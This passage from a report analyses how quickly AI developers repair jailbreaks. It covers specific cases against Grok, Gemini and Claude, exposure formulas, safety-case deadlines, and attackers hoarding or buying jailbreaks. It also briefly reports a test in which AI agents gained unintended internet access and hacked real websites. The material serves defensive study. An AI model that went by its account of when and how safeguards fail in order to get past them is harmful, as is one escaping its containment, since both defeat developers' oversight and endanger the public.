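Adversa AI sells a product that it says blocks this kind of attack, so it benefits from the attention. It also withheld the working prompts, which was responsible but makes its test harder to repeat. OECD's *Grok AI Vulnerability Enables Encrypted Data Exfiltration Attack* (2026), an entry in a public database of AI incidents, lists the flaw as unpatched, but an AI system wrote that summary, so it is not a second test. The best support for Adversa AI's account comes from Barton-Cooper, who got only an automated reply when he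 sent xAI a universal jailbreak in October 2025. The two outsiders had different findings, eight months apart, but describe similar treatment by xAI.

Adversa AI also used its technique to get past Gemini's safeguards but did not tell Google, because Google excludes jailbreaks from its disclosure programme. Even so, the technique worked much less often by August than in June. Adversa AI could not tell whether Google had updated its filters, changed the model or done both.

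This may have been a repair, but its start and end dates are unknown. Google might have found the technique independently, or a general improvement might have made it less effective by accident. If Google added examples of the technique to its training data or its tests, later versions of Gemini would probably resist it too. If the improvement was accidental, another model update could reverse it without anyone at Google noticing.

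### A jailbreak marked as resolved

A recent complaint against Anthropic raises the further problem that a bypass may still work after a developer has closed the report. The complaint appears in iGuRu.gr's *Anthropic* (2026), a 5 December article on a Greek technology site that links to a piece in the magazine IEEE Spectrum. A security researcher says he and collaborators at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute found seven ways to jailbreak language models, two of which worked on Claude. He reported those two to Anthropic, which marked them "resolved".

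A few days before Anthropic's IPO, he tried one of them again. He says Claude was vulnerable to exactly the same prompts, which even a basic list of blocked text should have caught. He also says the company did not answer his emails.

The jailbreak is called Inception. The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), part of the same institute, described a jailbreak of that name in *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (2025). It worked with almost identical wording on services from eight companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. CERT/CC considered it low in severity on its own but worried that so many systems shared the weakness.

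CERT/CC notified Anthropic on 6 March 2025 and published its note on 25 April, 50 days later. X, which then offered Grok, got 17 days' notice. CERT/CC wrote in the note that various companies had made statements and altered their services to prevent the jailbreak, but of the seven companies whose responses it listed, only DeepSeek had sent a statement. DeepSeek called the finding a traditional jailbreak and promised to keep improving its protections. CERT/CC recorded Anthropic's status as unknown.

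If the researcher's Inception is the same jailbreak, it worked on Claude about 21 months after Anthropic first heard of it. It may not have worked for that whole time, because Anthropic has replaced its models repeatedly since March 2025 and a fix for one model may not have carried over to the next. The company may also have closed the report without a fix because it judged the jailbreak minor, or reduced the success rate without getting it to zero. Each explanation calls for a different remedy, and an outsider can't tell which is right without knowing what Anthropic did when it marked the report "resolved".

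The complaint comes from one person, and it is reasonable to give a low-severity jailbreak low priority. But the complaint shows why a single fix date is weak evidence that a repair lasted. Check Point's retest of Lockdown Mode established that the fix worked in September 2026, but the test would have to be repeated after later updates to establish whether it still does.

### How long jailbreaks keep working

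A longitudinal study, which tests the same jailbreaks repeatedly over months or years, would measure repair times more directly than a collection of incidents. An early attempt to follow jailbreaks over time, Shen and colleagues' *"Do Anything Now"* (2024), is now mainly of historical interest. It covers 1,405 jailbreak prompts that people shared between December 2022 and December 2023. Five of the most effective succeeded in 95% of attempts against GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and the earliest of the five had been online for more than 240 days.

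The 240 days measure how long people could find the prompt, which may be longer than it worked well. A survival time measured in 2023 is also weak evidence about a system whose defences have changed several times since. CNAS recalls that when ChatGPT launched, a person could add the prompt that gave the study its name to almost any request and get an answer. Developers have since added classifiers, and attackers have responded with better methods. According to CNAS, defenders were making headway by January 2026, but AISI developed a much stronger method of attack the next month.

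A current study could run a fixed set of jailbreaks every week against each developer's main service. The researchers would record the model version and the number of attempts to tell a repair from a change of model. They would need to keep some variants of each jailbreak secret. Otherwise a developer could block the exact prompts in the study and appear to have repaired a weakness that anyone could still exploit by rewording the prompts.

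The study would also need the developers' cooperation, because monitoring systems would probably detect and suspend the test accounts. A researcher could then mistake a suspended account for a repaired safeguard. The tests of Grok, Gemini and Inception are small versions of such a study, each testing one technique at only a few points in time.

### The repair times side by side

The table puts the cases on one timeline, including the case from the beginning of the report in which contractors obtained an access key to Anthropic's models. Blank cells mark dates missing from the accounts described here.

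| Case | Developer told | Fix running | Last known to work | Time to patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Agent, flaws found by CAISI | | | | Within one business day |
| Anthropic, contractors' access key | April 2026 | April 2026 | | Same day |
| Fable 5, Amazon's bypass | 9 to 12 June 2026, probably | 1 July 2026 | 12 June 2026, when the model went offline | 19 to 22 days |
| ChatGPT, data leak | | 20 February 2026 | | |
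| ChatGPT, Lockdown Mode | | 18 September 2026 | | |
| ChatGPT, sexualised images | 28 January 2026 | | | |
| GPT-5.5, AISI's universal jailbreak | | | April 2026 | |
| Grok, data leak | 3 June 2026 | | 19 August 2026 | More than 77 days |
| Grok, Barton-Cooper's universal jailbreak | October 2025 | | | |
| Gemini, Adversa AI's technique | Not by the finder | | August 2026, less often | |
| Claude, Inception | 6 March 2025, if it is the same jailbreak | | Late 2026 | |

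Only three cases have a completed time to patch. The two fastest times were reported by the developers themselves and are for fixing a software fault and a stolen key. The third, for Fable 5, includes a government review that most repairs do not need. None of the cases gives a time for retraining a classifier against a jailbreak while the service keeps running, which is probably the repair developers make most often. The best published figures for that repair are still estimates and tests, such as Anthropic's one to ten days.

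Check Point waited for OpenAI to finish its repairs before publishing, so its accounts give fix dates, but they omit when the repairs began. Adversa AI published because xAI had not fixed the flaw, so its account gives a start date but no end date. Researchers who find a bypass could help outsiders measure repair times by publishing the date of discovery and the start and end dates of the repair, which would reveal no more about how the bypass works.

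Many repairs never become public. A developer whose own red team finds a jailbreak can fix it the same afternoon and has little reason to announce it. These repairs are probably faster than average, since nobody has to confirm an outsider's report, so leaving them out makes developers look slower than they are. Reports that developers ignore may also go unpublished, because the researcher gives up or has signed an agreement that forbids publication, and leaving those out makes developers look faster. Nobody knows how many cases of either kind exist, so there is no reason to expect the two errors to cancel out.

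Ordinary software flaws are easier to count because many get an identifier in a public catalogue called CVE. Duggan found no CVE identifier for the Lockdown Mode flaw. Most of the cases in the table became public because a security company or a journalist wrote about them, which favours well-known products, dramatic failures and finders with something to sell.

Even a complete list of bypasses would need careful averaging, because some would still be working. Suppose ten people report bypasses to a developer. The developer fixes five of them, after 1, 2, 2, 5 and 10 days. The other five still work when their finders last test them, after 7, 20, 50, 77 and 90 days. The average repair time is four days if the developer counts only the bypasses it fixed.

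The Kaplan–Meier method, which medical researchers use to estimate how long patients survive, also uses the unfinished cases. For each day on which a fix arrives, the researcher takes the bypasses still under observation, works out the share that survive that day, and multiplies the shares together:

share still working after 10 days = 9/10 × 7/9 × 6/7 × 4/5 = 0.48

The last fraction is out of five because one finder stopped testing on day 7. By this estimate, almost half of the bypasses still work after ten days, although the developer could truthfully report an average repair time of four days. The method assumes that a finder's decision to stop testing is unrelated to how soon the developer would have fixed the bypass. If finders stop because the developer has ignored them, that assumption fails and the true share still working is probably higher.

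## Whether a repair is fast enough

A two-day repair is fast enough to stop someone who needs three months of help from a model, but not someone who needs one answer. To judge a repair time, a developer has to estimate how long an attacker needs and how often new jailbreaks appear.

### One day in five to ten

Anthropic estimated in its 2025 safeguards report that highly effective, publicly known universal jailbreaks would be available on at most 10–20% of days. It counted a jailbreak as publicly known if anyone could find it by searching the internet for a word such as "jailbreak".

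The estimate is reassuring only if an attacker needs dozens of answers over weeks or months, as Anthropic assumed, because such a person would keep losing access partway through the work. Anthropic gave no calculation but offered three reasons for the estimate: jailbreaks for its classifiers were hard to find, few people had reason to look for them because the classifiers covered a small range of subjects, and the company expected to notice and repair them quickly.

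Anthropic also expected most jailbreaks to make the model's answers worse. In its public challenge, the jailbroken answers that passed averaged 4.8 points for useful detail, compared with 7.0 for a model without safeguards. Participants moved on as soon as an answer passed, so a more patient attacker might have scored closer to 7.0.

### How rare jailbreaks have to be

The share of time a system is exposed depends on how often jailbreaks appear and how long each one stays open. The calculation below relates these with a simple formula and is only an illustration.

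Suppose jailbreaks appear at random at a rate of r per day, and each stays open for D days. No jailbreak is open today only if none appeared during the past D days. Divide those days into n short intervals. The chance that a jailbreak appears in any one interval is about rD/n, so the chance that none appears in any of them is (1 − rD/n)ⁿ. As the intervals get shorter, this approaches exp(−rD), which is the number e, about 2.718, raised to the power −rD. At least one jailbreak is therefore open for this share of the time:

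share of time exposed = 1 − exp(−rD)

The formula also holds if some jailbreaks stay open longer than others, as long as D is the average time they stay open. With one new jailbreak every 30 days, an average of three days gives about 10%, and ten days gives about 28%. The last two columns of the table show how rare jailbreaks have to be to meet each end of Anthropic's range.

| Average days open | Share of time exposed, with one jailbreak every 30 days | To be exposed one day in five | To be exposed one day in ten |
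|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | One every 4.5 days | One every 9.5 days |
| 3 | 10% | One every 13 days | One every 28 days |
| 10 | 28% | One every 45 days | One every 95 days |
| 30 | 63% | One every 134 days | One every 285 days |

The longest time in Anthropic's range for adjusting a classifier was ten days. If every jailbreak kept working for that long, the company would meet its target only if new ones appeared no more than about once every six weeks.

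D is the length of the exposure window, which can be much longer than the time to patch. In the invented case at the beginning, the repair took two days but the window lasted 40. If a jailbreak like that appeared every 30 days, a developer that set D to two days would calculate an exposure of 6% instead of the correct 74%.

### Where the formula can mislead

Jailbreaks may not appear independently, because a new attack method or the release of a new model can produce many at once. If twelve jailbreaks appeared on the same day and engineers fixed them all within ten days, the model would be exposed for about 3% of the year. If the twelve appeared at random times and each took ten days to fix, the model would be exposed for about 28% of the year. Clustering can therefore reduce total exposure, provided engineers can repair everything at the same time.

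The rate also changes as attackers and defenders improve, so a developer cannot rely on last year's figure. CNAS recommends that US officials meet developers every month to track which side is ahead.

Even a developer that meets the target may not stop an attacker. Suppose someone works on a weapon for 90 days and can use three answers a day. If a jailbreak is available one day in five, that person can get 54 answers, or 27 if it is available one day in ten. To get them, the attacker would have to find every new jailbreak and avoid suspension. The gaps between jailbreaks would still cause serious delay if each question depended on the result of the last experiment, but much less if the attacker could save up questions for the next jailbreak.

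The length of each exposed period matters as well as the total time exposed. If a new jailbreak were found every 30 days on average and each took ten days to repair, the model would be exposed for about 12 days at a time, with an average of 30 days between exposed periods. An attacker who needs two months of uninterrupted help would rarely get it, even though the model would be exposed for more than a quarter of the time.

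### What happened after the estimate

In February 2026 Anthropic said it had not learned of any publicly known universal jailbreak since it introduced the classifiers in May 2025. If Anthropic would have noticed any that existed, they were probably rare. If one appeared every 90 days on average, about three would be expected in those nine months, and the chance of seeing none would be only about 5%. At that rate, the model would be exposed for about a tenth of the time even if each repair took only ten days.

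However, Anthropic said that jailbreaks reported privately by bounty participants and outside testers had taken longer to fix than it had hoped. It therefore seems to have met its target because public jailbreaks were rare, not because it repaired them quickly. Its threat intelligence contractors had found no universal jailbreaks in private forums either, but Anthropic acknowledged that they might not have gained access to the right ones.

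The estimate also covers only public jailbreaks. The contractor platforms that The Next Web described were running without Anthropic's biological-weapons classifiers, so they were exposed 100% of the time, whether or not anyone had published a jailbreak. Faster repair would not have helped, because nobody had noticed the fault. The blogger thezvi (2026) reports in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic changed its February risk rating from "very low" to "low" in its August 2026 Risk Report.

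### A deadline based on the attacker's progress

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes how a developer could work out how much time it has to respond. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use. The hypothetical developer in AISI's account, described earlier, comes from this paper.

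The developer first measures how much work its safeguards create for an attacker. Experts write a set of harmful requests that represents one path to harm, and red-teamers try to get the model to answer them. The developer scores each answer from 0, for no help, to 1, for as much help as the model would give without safeguards. This produces a curve for each red-teamer that shows how many requests they have had fulfilled after a given amount of time.

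Account bans would keep interrupting this test, so the developer lets red-teamers continue but adds the time they would have lost to a ban. A separate team estimates that time by trying to get around the identity checks for opening a new account.

The developer then uses the curves in an "uplift model", which estimates how much risk the AI adds:

added risk = attempts per year × harm per successful attempt × (chance of success with the AI − chance of success without it)

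Each chance of success is an average over attackers who are willing to work for different lengths of time. Safeguards reduce that chance by slowing attackers down. If an attacker makes Q requests a day, n requests take n/Q days without safeguards. With safeguards, the same progress takes n/Q + E(n) days, where E(n) is the time spent getting around them.

For example, suppose an attacker needs 60 answers and makes one request a day. Without safeguards, the work takes 60 days. If the safeguards add a day to each answer, the work takes 120 days. If 10% of attackers would keep going for 60 days but only 2% for 120, the safeguards stop four-fifths of those who would otherwise have finished. A universal jailbreak that took almost no effort to use would remove that protection.

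The developer chooses a threshold for the added risk and keeps comparing its risk estimate with that threshold after release. The risk forecast over the developer's whole reaction time must stay below the threshold, even if the safeguards suddenly stop working at the start of that period. If the developer cannot repair the safeguards in time, it has to restrict access.

Clymer and colleagues use one month as the reaction time but say this is an arbitrary stand-in. To check whether it is short enough, they simulate attackers who begin projects at different times and progress faster once a universal jailbreak appears. In their example, the risk takes three months to pass the threshold, so a developer that responds within one month has time to spare. Anthropic's 2025 plan similarly required the responsible executive to investigate and take corrective action within 30 days if the company learned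 of a change that could seriously weaken its safety argument.

The three-month figure comes from example settings, not measurements of real attackers. The simulation also assumes that a jailbreak does not change how many people attempt an attack or when they begin. That is doubtful for a jailbreak that makes the news, since it could encourage people who had thought the work too difficult. If it did, the risk would rise sooner and the developer would have less time to repair the safeguard.

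Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that some of the uplift model's assumptions are false, but argue that a developer can choose cautious versions of them. They think an uncertain model is generally more useful than none. They also warn that too much caution would produce false alarms and burden companies unnecessarily. In 2025 Anthropic did not think anyone could confidently quantify the risk of catastrophe, so it aimed instead to put significant obstacles in the way of the most likely attacks. But without an estimate of how quickly risk would rise after its safeguards failed, a developer has no clear basis for choosing between a repair deadline of three days and one of 30.

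### Testing a 24-hour repair cycle

The hypothetical developer in the safety case aims to respond to most jailbreaks much sooner than the one-month limit. It adds newly discovered jailbreaks to the training data for its model and classifiers, and updates both every 24 hours. This schedule is demanding because checks before release can add days to repairing even a classifier alone.

Testing such an update cycle is difficult because red-teamers and real attackers use a jailbreak at different rates. A red-teamer who finds a universal jailbreak could get every answer in the test set within hours, before the next update. A real attacker may benefit from only a few answers a day, because they spend the rest of the day on other work. Experts in the example set the maximum at three. During the test, the developer therefore updates the safeguards after 24 hours or three fulfilled requests, whichever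 comes first.

If the safeguards are strong, red-teamers will rarely find a jailbreak, so the developer will have few chances to test its repairs. Clymer and colleagues suggest making many variations of each jailbreak found and giving each variation to a different red-teamer. The developer can then see how much help different people get before the updates stop them, instead of relying on one person's result, which may depend on luck.

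This test is most useful for measuring the repair itself. If the developer can see all the red team's requests, it learns of each jailbreak immediately, whereas a real one might circulate for weeks before the developer finds it. The limit of three answers a day is also too low for an attacker who has prepared a long list of questions.

### When one answer or a few minutes is enough

Peng and colleagues, who proposed repairing classifiers using a few examples, warned that fast repair may be inadequate when a single answer can directly cause substantial harm. Fast repair works better when attackers need a long series of exchanges, because the developer can interrupt the attack.

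How much a developer gains from working faster depends on how much help an attacker needs. If an attacker needs 60 days of continuous help, reducing the exposure from ten days to one makes little difference, because both are far too short for the attacker. If one answer is enough and attackers arrive at random, the same reduction prevents about 90% of the harmful uses, but the remaining 10% may still cause a disaster.

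AI agents can further shorten the time available for a repair. According to Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026), attackers who use AI can work faster at every stage of a cyberattack, against more targets and with fewer resources. A jailbroken agent that needed ten minutes for each attack could carry out 144 in a day, one after another. OpenAI set a target of 30 minutes for alerts from its monitoring, but the agent could complete three attacks in that time.

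A system that automatically pauses an agent before a dangerous action would help more than a faster repair. It would have to cover every place where agents run, and it would sometimes interrupt legitimate work. thezvi describes an Anthropic test in which AI systems had unintended internet access 141,006 times and hacked real websites in three incidents. The company noticed only in a later review. This was a failure to contain agents during testing, not a jailbreak, but it shows that an agent can do harm long before anyone starts a repair.

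Clymer and colleagues write that a developer probably could not update its safeguards quickly enough against such threats, and they leave this problem for future work.

### Jailbreaks that attackers save for later

An attacker may keep a jailbreak secret until a more capable model comes out. The dlscience post *Attackers are not burning their best jailbreaks (yet)* offers a simple model of when waiting would benefit the attacker. Using a jailbreak makes it easier for the developer to discover. Waiting gives the attacker a more useful model to attack, but the jailbreak may stop working in the meantime.

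Let h be the jailbreak's half-life, the number of months after which it has a 50% chance of still working. Let τ be the number of months in which model capability doubles. The model assumes that each doubling adds the same amount of value for the attacker, so a jailbreak worth $100 today would be worth $200 after one doubling and $300 after two. The expected value of waiting w months, compared with using the jailbreak now, is

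2^(−w/h) × (1 + w/τ)

This is highest when w = h/ln 2 − τ, where ln 2 is about 0.69. If w is negative, the attacker should use the jailbreak immediately. dlscience takes τ to be about 4.3 months, an estimate by METR, an organisation that measures AI abilities. The table gives the results for four half-lives.

| Half-life | Best wait | Chance it still works then | Expected value compared with immediate use |
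|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | None | 100% | 1.0 |
| 3 months | About a day | Almost 100% | 1.0 |
| 6 months | 4.4 months | 60% | 1.2 |
| 12 months | 13 months | 47% | 1.9 |

Waiting therefore benefits an attacker only if a jailbreak's half-life is longer than about three months. A developer that made jailbreaks fail sooner would remove the reason to hoard them. Some attackers might then use theirs at once, but on a weaker model than if they had waited, and the developer would have a chance to detect the jailbreaks.

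dlscience thinks it reasonably likely that some well-funded groups are hoarding jailbreaks, as attackers do with unknown software flaws, but the model does not establish this. The post cites an estimate that such software flaws typically survive for about five years. Jailbreaks probably don't last as long, because developers replace their AI models far more often than most companies replace their software. The value of waiting could grow faster or slower than the model assumes.

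If hoarding is common, though, a developer's record of past jailbreaks will make its safeguards look stronger than they are, because the rate r in the exposure formula would count only the jailbreaks that people revealed. Clymer and colleagues' simulation avoids part of this problem because it assumes the safeguards fail completely. But the developer can respond within a month only if it notices the failure.

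### Finding private jailbreaks

In 2025 Anthropic considered it unlikely that an attacker would obtain a universal jailbreak privately. The attacker would have to find it well before everyone else looking for one, including bounty participants, or buy it from someone who sold only to people who would not report it. A buyer would also risk detection. The bounty makes it harder to find a jailbreak well before others do, since Anthropic reports that an average of more than 100 people a month were active in it between May 2025 and February 2026.

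The second route may be more likely than it sounds. ZeroFox's *LLM Jailbreak Chatter on the Deep and Dark Web* (2026) reports continuous discussion of alleged jailbreaks on hidden parts of the internet. ZeroFox sells threat intelligence, and an alleged jailbreak may not work, so the report is better evidence of interest in jailbreaks than of a supply of effective ones. Barton-Cooper and Gleave add that finders who object to the bounties' confidentiality terms often publish on X instead, where the developer can at least see what they found.

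Monitoring can detect a hoarded jailbreak only once its owner starts testing it. Peng and colleagues point out that people may try a jailbreak on minor requests before dangerous ones. A developer that investigates successful jailbreaks on harmless-looking subjects could therefore get an early warning, although a careful hoarder would test as little as possible.

The developer could also buy jailbreaks. In Clymer and colleagues' safety case, it does so whenever the black-market price falls below what an inexperienced attacker, defined as someone with less than $30,000, might conceivably pay. If the model is easy to break, the developer might have to keep buying them, because sellers could make new ones cheaply. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* estimates that an attacker could jailbreak Grok 4.5 in its weakest domain for $24.

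Buying jailbreaks is more useful when they are rare and expensive, because each purchase may remove one of only a few. But a seller can also sell the same jailbreak to a criminal, and a reliable buyer encourages more people to produce jailbreaks. The developer therefore has to repair each jailbreak quickly after buying it. A bounty has similar drawbacks but is easier to run legally and may reach people who would never deal with a black market.

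Another approach is to find jailbreaks before attackers do. According to thezvi, Anthropic wants its internal red team to be better at finding potential jailbreaks than all its bounty participants combined, and aims to reach that level before its models can largely automate AI research. This would leave fewer weaknesses known only to attackers, but Anthropic would still have to repair the ones its red team found.

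### When new jailbreaks appear faster than repairs

The exposure formula assumes that engineers can start repairing every jailbreak as soon as it appears. If one team repairs them one at a time, a queue can form. Suppose each repair takes ten days and a new jailbreak appears every eight days. In 40 days, five jailbreaks appear and the team fixes four. After a year, about nine are unrepaired, and the model has been exposed almost continuously.

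A queue also forms when a repair takes slightly less time than the average gap between new jailbreaks, because jailbreaks arrive at random and sometimes bunch together. If each repair takes ten days and a new jailbreak appears every 12 days on average, each jailbreak would stay open for an average of 35 days, 25 of them spent waiting for its repair to begin. A developer could accurately report a ten-day repair time, but that figure would leave out the wait.

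Some models may already have a large backlog of jailbreaks to fix. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that researchers found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in each of two such models. Fixing 100 of them one at a time, at ten days each, would take 1,000 days, but engineers can train a classifier on many jailbreaks in one round, and a good repair also stops related ones.

Fixes that also block new jailbreaks can stop a backlog from growing. If earlier repairs already block half of the new jailbreaks in the first example, the team has to fix one every 16 days instead of every eight, and the average jailbreak stays open for about 18 days.

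Sometimes a repair requires a redesign. When government testers found a sophisticated universal jailbreak, Anthropic made a fundamental change to its safeguards instead of only patching that jailbreak. A redesign is slow, but it may save time overall if it prevents many later repairs.

Whether a fast repair helps depends partly on whether other companies repair their models. In *From safety research prompt to cross model universal*, Barton-Cooper describes a jailbreak that worked on models from several companies. He tried to tell all of them. Some fixed it, but others later released new models that still had the weakness. An attacker can use one of those, or a downloaded copy that nobody can update. If the unrepaired model is as capable as the repaired ones, a fast repair elsewhere may only change which company's model the attacker uses.

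### Stronger defences from the start

In the exposure formula, making jailbreaks ten times rarer reduces exposure as much as making repairs ten times faster. Once repairs take only a few days, making jailbreaks rarer may be easier, because confirmation, testing and rollout are hard to shorten further.

Developers have made large improvements this way. According to Anthropic, its first classifiers reduced the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%. In the December 2025 talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Xander Davies of AISI reported that the time needed to jailbreak some models had risen from ten minutes to seven hours within six months. With this 42-fold increase, people who searched for as many hours as before would find about one forty-second as many jailbreaks. That would reduce the share of time exposed by as much as closing each jailbreak in one day instead of 42.

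The calculation is optimistic, because people search harder for jailbreaks when a model is more useful and automated attacks keep improving. Davies' team also broke every system it tested, so stronger defences did not remove the need for repairs. He attributed the stronger defences to engineering work. He found only a weak relationship between a model's general ability and its resistance to jailbreaks, so a developer cannot expect its next model to be safer just because it is more capable.

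FAR.AI published a minimum standard for safeguards alongside its comparison of attack costs. The standard is based entirely on defences that some developers already use, so companies with weaker safeguards could make much of the improvement without new research. Adopting those defences would probably reduce their exposure more than a faster repair team would.

Strong defences matter most where one answer or a few minutes of an agent's work could cause severe harm, because a repair would come too late. Clymer and colleagues' hypothetical developer does not release a model if its estimated risk is above the threshold. For these faster threats, the estimate would have to include the harm attackers could do on the first day a jailbreak worked. If that harm alone exceeded the threshold, the developer would have to limit the dangerous ability to verified users or withhold it from everyone.
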